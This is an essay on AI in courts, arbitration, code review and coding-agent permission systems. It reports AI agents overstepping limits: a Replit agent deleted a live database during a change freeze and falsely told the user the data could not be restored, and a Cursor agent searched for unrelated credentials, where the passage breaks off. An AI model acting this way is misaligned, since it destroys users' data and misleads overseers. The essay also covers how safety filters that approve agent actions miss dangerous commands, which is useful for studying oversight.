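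American federal judges have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that the guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces, and asks them to consider whether to disclose their use of it. These are suggestions, and attempts to write formal rules have stalled, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

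English judges may not use AI as a substitute for engaging with the evidence themselves when they find facts. The American debate is about AI as a source of evidence. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would regulate machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert witness. The other side can't cross-examine a program about how it produced an opinion, as it could an expert.

Risk scores reached the courts long before chatbots. When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, the file included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It let judges consider such scores, with written warnings about their limits, but not use them to decide whether to imprison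 someone or for how long. That restriction is hard to enforce because nobody can see how much a score influenced a judge.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The Act exempts purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments. Recital 61 states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law but creates no duty by itself, and none of the Act's articles forbids an AI judge outright. The oversight duty in Article 14 is binding but will not apply to these systems until December 2027. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a government that wanted automated judgments would also generally need a statute authorising them.

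All these rules depend on a distinction between decisions a machine makes and decisions it only assists. Sir Geoffrey Vos, head of civil justice in England and Wales until late 2026, considers this distinction the hardest problem in the area. Vos (2026) points out in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* that AI can give a judge advice much faster than the judge can check it. A judge who approves forty AI-drafted rulings in an afternoon has complied with the wording of most of these rules but has hardly decided the cases.

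### The withdrawn orders

In July 2025 a federal court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order without its usual review. Such an order binds the parties at once. Judge Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it and that an early draft had gone onto the public record by mistake. The defendants pointed out errors in the order, and three days after issuing it, the court replaced it and removed the original from public view.

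Around the same time, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a securities decision that his staff had also prepared with the help of AI. He blamed "human error" for its release, Reuters (2025) reports. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

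Both judges said their normal review had not taken place, so we can't tell how many errors it would have caught. The incidents do show that a court needs something that physically stops an unapproved draft from going out. Neals banned his clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI and set up several levels of review, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. The printouts are probably the most useful change, because they put the source in front of the reviewer and work equally well against human mistakes.

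### How AI compares with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The defendant was a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The researchers varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was not supposed to matter legally. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he mocked the tribunal.

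The model ran 25 times on each of the four combinations. When precedent supported the conviction, it upheld the sympathetic man's conviction every time and the unsympathetic man's 24 times out of 25. The human judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction only 40 per cent of the time, but the unsympathetic man's every time. Across the experiment, precedent had no significant effect on the judges. The students behaved much more like the model.

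None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. In three cases, about one in ten, the judge's reasons supported the opposite result from the one the judge chose. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in the model's 100 rulings.

The experiment does not establish that GPT-4o was the better judge. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so departing from it was not necessarily a mistake, and a judge might reasonably treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended. The 31 judges had only an hour and were split into groups of about eight. The model worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long for it. Running one model a hundred times is also not equivalent to asking a hundred independent judges. However, tests on many other models largely confirmed the result, so it does not depend on one product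 that is now old.

The model was also hard to steer. When Posner and Saran prompted it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, its responses mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared. A government that wanted a more merciful AI judge therefore could not count on instructions to produce one.

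In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) described legal proceedings to members of the American public, varying whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Other things being equal, people rated human judges as fairer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision made the AI seem fairer, and could make it seem as fair as a human who offered neither. The gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough people expected the judge to be than with distinctively human qualities. If so, part of the gap should shrink as AI judges prove accurate and thorough, although people may feel differently when they lose a real case than when they read about an imaginary one.

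A later paper, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), reports that explanations about fairness led participants to make fairer parole decisions with AI advice. It measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is imperfect because it also counts agreement with correct recommendations.

### The argument for a human judge

Better results would not settle the matter for those who think that people have a right to a human judge. Their argument goes like this:

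1. A judge exercises public authority. A court can take away a person's home, children or liberty without their agreement.
2. Anyone subject to that power is owed a hearing, and reasons that respond to what they said.
3. Somebody must also be accountable for the ruling.
4. A machine can't hear or answer reasons in the required sense, and can't be held to account. It therefore may not judge.

The claim about public authority is hard to dispute, but what counts as a hearing is less clear. A language model can provide one if a hearing means that a good argument can change the result, since GPT-4o's rulings changed with the precedent. If the stated reasons must be the real ones, the federal judges in the experiment seem not to have provided a hearing either, and a model's explanation is no better proof of how it reached its answer.

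Some people still believe that a person should be judged by someone who could know what it is to lose a home or a child. The retired Supreme Court justice Lord Sumption calls judging a fundamentally human role, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. No improvement in AI would answer this objection, but those who raise it should also say how many additional wrong judgments they would accept to keep judges human.

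Litigants in England and America generally can't sue a judge for damages over a bad ruling, so liability is a weak reason to require a human judge. Judges are instead held accountable by having to give reasons in public, facing appeals and, for serious misconduct, losing their office. A court could also publish a machine's reasons and allow appeals against its rulings.

Independence is harder to reproduce. A government can't easily dismiss a judge who rules against it, but whoever controls a model can alter it after an unwelcome ruling. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. A statute could put the model under an independent body and forbid changes without a public process. People would then have to govern the model, but neither independence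 nor accountability would require them to decide each case.

### Huq's objection, and what else litigants are owed

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to treat people as individuals, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them supports a right that general. Human officials also make mistakes, give poor reasons and rely on generalisations. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which a person could enforce in court.

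Checking calibration works best for risk scores. A score is calibrated if, among defendants given a 20 per cent chance of missing their trial, about 20 per cent do miss it. A court can check that, at least for the defendants it releases. But nothing that happens later shows whether a dismissal was unfair or a parent's plan was in the child's best interests. Researchers could compare a machine's rulings with those of a panel of judges, but the judges could be wrong. Huq would limit machines to what predictive tools can technically do, which leaves a good deal of judging to people. His objection also does not rule out a narrower right to a human judge, covering only decisions in which a court uses force against someone.

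The same article of the European Convention that may require a human judge also entitles litigants to a hearing "within a reasonable time". Suppose a court decides 10,000 small claims a year, and that judges get 8 per cent of them wrong and software 5 per cent. Insisting on judges would then mean 300 more wrong decisions a year and a longer wait for everyone. Most people with a dispute over a £600 boiler repair would probably choose the software, but deciding where a child will live is a different matter.

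Consistency matters because two defendants with the same facts should not get different results just because one is more likeable. But if every court used the same model and it misread a statute, they would all make the same mistake. When human judges read a statute differently, their disagreement alerts the appeal courts to the problem.

### Why arbitration is different

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose authority comes from the parties' agreement. The parties can already choose the procedure and the applicable law, so Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, sees no great reason to worry if they choose a machine as arbitrator. Any right to a human decision belongs to the litigants, who can waive it. eBay settles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90 per cent of them without human intervention.

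The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. It covers two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents without witnesses, and both sides must agree to use it. The developers trained it on about 1,400 earlier cases of this type, according to Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025).

With the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, each side first confirms that the AI has summarised its case correctly. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it as his or her own, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell what the human changed.

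The parties are well placed to check the summary, because they know their own case and have every reason to object to errors. The arbitrator has the harder task of reviewing a finished draft, which the primary-care doctors did badly when they missed two-thirds of the flawed replies to patients. The AAA claims savings of at least 35 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, while Akin's *International Arbitration* projects a larger time saving, with cases taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Some of that saving presumably comes from the arbitrator spending fewer hours on each case.

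The AAA's account omits the number of cases and the share of drafts that arbitrators changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the human review has any effect. The association intends to expand to other kinds of dispute as the technology matures. In August 2026, Vos still described the service as limited to small, document-only construction cases, with a ceiling of either $25,000 or $50,000.

Parties who agree to a human arbitrator have not agreed to let a machine decide their dispute. A Canadian court has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI, apparently the first decision of its kind, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. Parties using the AAA's process know that AI writes the draft, so they would find it harder to make that complaint, but they could still argue that the human never exercised independent judgment.

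AI arbitration works only if the parties really consent to it. Two building firms can agree to use it to save money after a dispute arises. But a homeowner who signs a builder's standard contract with an AI arbitration clause on page nine has hardly waived the right to a human decision-maker. Courts could require companies to get a consumer's separate agreement after the dispute begins, when the consumer knows what is at stake.

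### Would an appeal to a human be enough?

Courts could let software rule first and give the loser an appeal to a judge. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes such an appeal as an important safeguard. In England this would need legislation, and Vos asks whether the law should preserve a final appeal to a human in every case. He thinks removing that last human decision would fundamentally threaten the rule of law, though he expects machines to settle many small disputes.

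In the earlier example, the software decided 500 of 10,000 small claims wrongly. If 24 per cent of the people who wrongly lost and 12 per cent of those who rightly lost then appeal, judges hear 1,260 cases instead of 10,000. If the judges are wrong in 8 per cent of these, regardless of which side should have won, they correct about 110 of the software's errors and introduce about 91 new ones, so the total falls only from 500 to about 480.

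Letting people appeal a machine's ruling to a human judge makes the system more legitimate, because everyone who wants a human hearing gets one and the rest get a quick answer. It does little for accuracy, so the court would still need to audit a random sample of rulings, including those that nobody appealed. To make the system more legitimate, the judge must hear the whole case afresh, since an appeal limited to errors of law, as many are today, would leave the software's findings of fact untouched. People without a lawyer must also be able to afford the appeal, and the judge should form a view before reading the machine's ruling.

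If a machine decides a small debt claim, an appeal to a human judge would probably satisfy the right to be heard, since the court can order repayment if the appeal succeeds. An appeal would not be enough for a prison sentence, because winning it after three months in prison cannot give the defendant that time back. A human judge therefore has to decide first in those cases.

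## Who must approve a change to software, and why?

In most fields, anyone may write and sell software without a licence. The rules on who must approve a change therefore come mainly from industry standards, contracts and employers, and few explicitly require the approver to be human.

Programmers write a program as source code, which is text that sets out what a computer should do. A team keeps the current version in a repository, a shared store for the code. To change it, a programmer edits a separate copy and submits the differences, usually as a "pull request". Automated tests run on the new version, and a colleague reads the changed lines, then approves them or asks for corrections. Someone then merges the change into the main version, which the team later uses to build the program for customers.

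For example, an online shop might want to offer free delivery on orders of £50 or more. If the programmer writes the rule as "greater than 50", a customer who spends exactly £50 will pay for delivery. A test reveals the mistake only if somebody thought to try an order of exactly £50. A colleague who knows what the shop intended may notice it by reading the line.

Employers decide most of the details of who must approve a change to software. UC Irvine's *OIT Code Review Standard* recommends one reviewer for small teams and two for teams of four or more developers. UC Davis' *Practice #12* explains that services such as GitHub can block a change until a teammate approves it.

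### What the written standards require

Businesses that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card companies enforce by contract. The standard requires custom software to be reviewed for security flaws before release. Rule 6.2.3.1, which the reference site WithPCI reproduces, applies only to manual reviews. The reviewer must know about secure coding and can't be the code's author, and management must approve the change. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

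The code review rule in PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, sets conditions for human reviewers but doesn't require a human to do the review. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, written to comply with the standard, lets staff review code manually or automatically. An AI reviewer that was good at finding security flaws would therefore probably satisfy the rule. A separate rule, 6.5.1, requires authorised parties to approve changes to live systems, but they don't have to read the code.

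The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, requires managers of American companies listed on a stock exchange to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. These controls are meant to guard against false accounts. The Act does not mention code review, but auditors check whether anyone could alter the accounting software without authorisation. Companies usually respond by separating duties, so that the programmer who writes a change to the payroll system cannot also put it into use. The Act does not rule out an AI reviewer as one of these controls, but the reviewer would be worthless if the programmer could rewrite its instructions.

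Aviation regulators accept a standard called DO-178C for the software in airliners. For the most critical software, whose failure could cause a crash, 30 of the standard's 71 objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the developer, or a tool that achieves the same result, must do the checking. An AI reviewer is therefore possible in principle. But if nobody checks a tool's output, the company must first show that the tool is reliable for that purpose. This is hard to do for a language model, which may answer the same question differently on different days.

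The FDA's guidance on medical software, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), is looser. It recommends that people who did not design the software evaluate it, especially where the risk is high, but it does not bind manufacturers. A manufacturer with good evidence that its AI reviewer worked could argue that using the reviewer met the guidance's aim.

Only the Linux kernel's policy requires human sign-off. Thousands of people contribute to the kernel, which is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they wrote the code or have the right to submit it under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents to add this line because "only humans can legally certify" a contribution's origin. The person who submits AI-generated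 code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

An AI may help review a change to the Linux kernel, but a person must still sign it. This policy grew out of a 2025 meeting where the kernel's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin offered to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. Enforcement would be difficult because a maintainer can't tell whether the person who signed a change read it.

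### How often AI-written changes are good enough

A change can pass every automated test and still be unacceptable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have merged only about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. Some of the rest were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

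The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes.

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent. If all 47 were sound, the false override rate (f) was 0.32, and even maintainers who caught every bad change would reduce errors only if more than about 24 per cent of changes were bad. This calculation makes review look worse than it is, because a maintainer who asks for corrections usually delays a good change rather than losing it. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks.

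FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, now grades AI on the stricter standard. Each task is a real problem from an open-source project, graded using hidden tests and a maintainer's own criteria, such as whether the change follows the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require for approval, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*.

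Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, the latest version of the benchmark. This was the highest score in the company's comparison. Cognition chose hard tasks, so models should do better on everyday work, but a maintainer who reviews the best public model's changes on hard problems still has plenty to correct.

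In one large project, the share of an AI agent's changes that the team accepted varied widely by task. In May 2025 Microsoft began letting GitHub's coding agent propose changes to the core of .NET, a platform on which many business programs run. Daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* reports that the agent submitted 878 changes over ten months. The team merged 535, or 67.9 per cent of those it had decided on. The rate was 84.7 per cent for clean-up work and 54.5 per cent for making the code faster. Better written instructions for the agent raised the overall rate from 41.7 to about 71 per cent.

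Security flaws are harder to spot, because a program with one usually works normally. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) set coding agents 200 tasks from real projects. One agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 61 per cent of the tasks but secure code in only 10.5 per cent. The researchers chose tasks in which human programmers had introduced a flaw, so these figures do not show that AI is worse than people. CodeRabbit (2025) compared AI-assisted and human work in 470 pull requests and counted about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. However, CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer, and the models in both studies are now old.

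Human reviewers find fewer functional errors than one might expect. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius found that about three-quarters of the problems reviewers raised made the code harder to maintain without affecting what it did. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) asked 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that did not exist.

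### Checking more code than people can read

On 30 November 2026 GitHub wrote that every pull request still needs a review before it merges, but that people can't read every line of the growing volume of AI-written code. The post, reprinted in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), announces a product that combines several AI reviewers. The .NET team had already found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

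Automated tests are the oldest substitute for reading the code. A large program may have tens of thousands, and a computer can run them all after every change. But they cover only what somebody thought to test, and the AI increasingly writes them too. Tests made up 65.7 per cent of the lines that the agent added to .NET, and the team warned that such tests may treat wrong behaviour as correct. An agent that misunderstood the shop's delivery rule could write faulty code and a test that requires a delivery charge on a £50 order, and the code would pass.

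If the AI is rewriting an existing program, the team can compare the old and new versions. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a post about a developer who used AI to translate part of the Ladybird web browser into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Both versions had to produce identical output, down to the last byte. The translation came to 25,000 lines and took two weeks. Chacon, in *Grit*, describes a similar rewrite of Git, the program most teams use to store their code. The rewrite passes all the original's tests. However, this method preserves the old program's mistakes and cannot check a new feature.

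AI reviewers can read everything, but they may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. If a model cannot detect one flaw in four, then no number of reviewers based on that model will catch more than three-quarters of the flaws. An AI reviewer based on a different developer's model may help if it misses different flaws.

The strongest substitute for human review is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says, checked line by line by a small, well-tested program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 errors in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, did best. After about six years of computing time, the researchers had found no wrong translations in the parts that the proof covered. People still have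 to read the specification, because a proof that the shop's software charges for delivery on orders up to and including £50 would be valid even if that isn't the rule the shop wants.

### What people checked in two large rewrites

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the rewrite took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and the fullest account of the rewrite is his own.

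*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a process in which one copy of Claude wrote each piece of code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that would have released the same memory twice. Bun's existing tests, which do not depend on the language Bun is written in, then made about 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. The new version had to pass the tests on six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted.

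The merged change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading it would have taken one person about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner instead concentrated on the process:

- He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and read the resulting guides.
- He watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point they were replacing code that would not compile with empty placeholders.
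- He checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions, and read "a lot of the code" alongside the original.
- Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running, and tried the program himself.

By July the team had found and fixed 19 errors that the rewrite had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the version released to users. The developers' version worked, so testing it would not have revealed the error, and a person comparing the two passages could easily have missed it.

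The new version also fixed 128 errors in the old one. The two counts are not directly comparable, because users had years to find errors in the old version and only weeks to find them in the new one. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the rewritten Bun since June, which is a much harder test than a demonstration. Willison found evidence of the rewritten version in his own copy of Claude Code. Humans still review the fixes Claude proposes when automatic testing finds new errors.

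GitHub kept people more involved when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub, who led the work, reports that AI agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. The team replaced the old software piece by piece through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

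Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). The pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines, compared with about 17 for the human-written changes in METR's study. At 500 lines an hour, a pull request of average size would take more than 12 hours to read. "Human review" can therefore describe very different amounts of checking.

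Both teams knew exactly what the new program should do, because the old one already did it. Many old systems in banks and governments have few tests, and the people who wrote them are gone. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to think that AI lets a few engineers modernise millions of lines of such code in months. Bun's success does not refute that, because few of those systems have anything like its tests.

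### Teams that have dropped human review

StrongDM, whose products control who can reach a business's servers and databases, has an AI team that does not allow humans to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). People describe what the software should do and the situations it must handle, and agents write and test the code until it works.

Instead of reviewing code, the team tests it against scenarios stored outside the codebase, so that the agents can't write code merely to pass them. According to *Software Factory paradigm*, agents also built imitations of outside services such as Slack, which let the team run unlimited tests. The team judges the software by how often it gives a satisfactory result across many runs. The approach is expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $250,000 in a working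 year.

OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a similar project, in which a team that grew from three engineers to seven produced a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The team estimated that this took about a tenth of the usual time. Engineers could review changes but didn't have to. If the team averaged five people, each was responsible for roughly 1,900 new lines per working day, which would take almost four hours to read. Two months earlier, another OpenAI article, *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), had described keeping humans "fully accountable for every line that ships". An engineer who accepts that responsibility without reading the code has little chance of preventing errors in it.

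Speed and volume do not show whether the software is safe. The best evidence would be the number of faults that users and attackers found over a year, compared with similar software that people had reviewed. Willison, in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, asks how banning review could be sensible when language models are so prone to "inhuman mistakes". The hidden scenarios partly address this concern, because they test how the software behaves, whatever kind of mistake the model made. They are weaker against security flaws, because attackers look for situations that the scenarios don't cover.

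Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. If a reviewed change causes harm, investigators can ask the reviewer why it seemed safe. At StrongDM they would have to ask who chose the scenarios and whether those were adequate. Those are reasonable questions, but the team has to record who chose the scenarios so that investigators know whom to ask.

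### Fraud, copyright and shared understanding

The need for a second person to find defects depends on how well AI writes code, so it is a capability ground. The other reasons for a second person do not depend on this. They are not legitimacy grounds either, because online shoppers, for example, are not entitled to a website that a human approved.

Preventing fraud requires a second party even if the code is flawless. A dishonest programmer at a bank could ask an AI to move a fraction of a penny from each interest payment into a private account, and a better model might carry out the theft more skillfully. Requiring a second approver protects the bank because the programmer would need an accomplice. An AI reviewer could provide the same protection if another department controlled it and the programmer could neither change nor overrule it. But if one person directs both the AI that writes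 the code and the AI that reviews it, the duties are no longer separate, no matter how many agents take part.

Copyright is a reason to require sign-off mainly because it settles who is liable. A programmer who signs for AI-generated code usually can't know whether the model has reproduced someone else's work, and reading the code will rarely reveal it. Software that searches published code for matches would detect copying better. But the signature on a kernel contribution gives the project a person to question and hold responsible if a copyright owner complains. A signature can't solve every problem with the code's origin. The kernel's licence relies on copyright to make people share their changes, and the US Copyright Office considers that purely AI-generated material has no copyright.

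Of the reasons to require approval, teams are most likely to overlook shared understanding. When colleagues read each other's changes, more than one person learns how the program works, so somebody can repair it if the author leaves. In *I Shipped Rust. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou describes releasing a program in a language he can't write. Sumner tried to avoid this problem by keeping the Rust version of Bun close to the old Zig version, so that anyone who knew the Zig code could follow it. A team could also maintain shared understanding without approving every change. Its engineers could regularly explain parts of the program to each other, or repair a planted fault without AI, to check whether anyone still understands the code.

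## Which actions on live computer systems need a person's permission?

Reviewing a coding agent's code doesn't reveal everything the agent did, because the effects of its actions may never appear in the code (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). An agent also runs commands, installs software, deletes files and sometimes puts a new version of a program into use. If it deletes a customer database while correcting a spelling mistake, the change a colleague reviews may contain only the corrected spelling.

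In a survey of 203 users, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026).

### From asking every time to automatic approval

Coding agents originally stopped before any action that might do damage, showed the user the command and waited for a yes or no. Claude Code still does this in its Manual mode, asking before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

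A long task can produce dozens of permission requests, and many users turned them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

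On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project, which developers can review later in the project's history. A second AI model checks most other actions. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for permission.

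Amazon added a similar option to its own coding agent, Kiro, in November, but left it off by default. Kiro's filter approves an action, blocks it or, if the case is unclear, refers it to the user. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report on a week of use inside Amazon. Fixed rules settled about 70 per cent of actions, and the filter referred about 2 per cent of the rest to the user, or roughly six in every 1,000 actions overall. Without the filter, Kiro's command-line version had sent about 158 in every 1,000 actions to users for approval, although that figure comes from a different group.

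People also grant Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent, The Decoder reports. Part of this increase may reflect people changing a default setting they disliked, according to Anthropic's account, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to be watching the agent instead of approving its actions in advance, which works only if they can react before the damage is done.

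### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 per cent according to the company's August figures. Kiro's users approved 97.1 per cent.

These approval rates don't show that users are careless, because most requests are for harmless commands. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A user who approves 97 per cent refuses 30, and those 30 could include all five dangerous requests or none of them. At that rate, the requests interrupt the user about 33 times for each refusal.

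Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents. A rejection may only mean that the user wants something changed, but the rate suggests that people do read requests about what they want done. In a survey of 21 experienced developers for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the earlier findings on automation bias and rare errors.

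The filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had refused six of the 116 it allowed, so also requiring a person's approval for every command would have raised the number stopped to 943.

Anthropic sells the tool and benefits if people trust its filter. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with their own database at risk. Even so, a developer would have to be more than six times as attentive as these testers to match the filter.

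### How often the filters are wrong

The filter's miss rate depends heavily on the test. In March, Anthropic tried it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, its miss rate was 7 per cent on artificial attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81 per cent in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because many risky changes were edits to project files, which skip the filter.

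The filter wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, then at the March rates the filter would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous action is more than five times as bad as a needless block. It almost always is, since a blocked agent can usually try another way.

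A filter that blocks more commands is not necessarily safer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a filter called TS-Guard, which blocked 39 per cent of commands in one set of tasks but stopped the harmful command in only 9 per cent of the dangerous tasks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

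### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software. He had declared a freeze, barring any changes without his approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

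Lemkin could have prevented the data loss only if the platform had held the command until he approved it, which the freeze evidently did not do. He limited the damage afterwards by trying to restore the data instead of relying on the agent's answer. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones.

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder describes the sequence (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*):

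1. During a routine task on a staging system, a rehearsal copy of the live one, the agent found that its login details didn't match.
2. It searched for other credentials and found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file.
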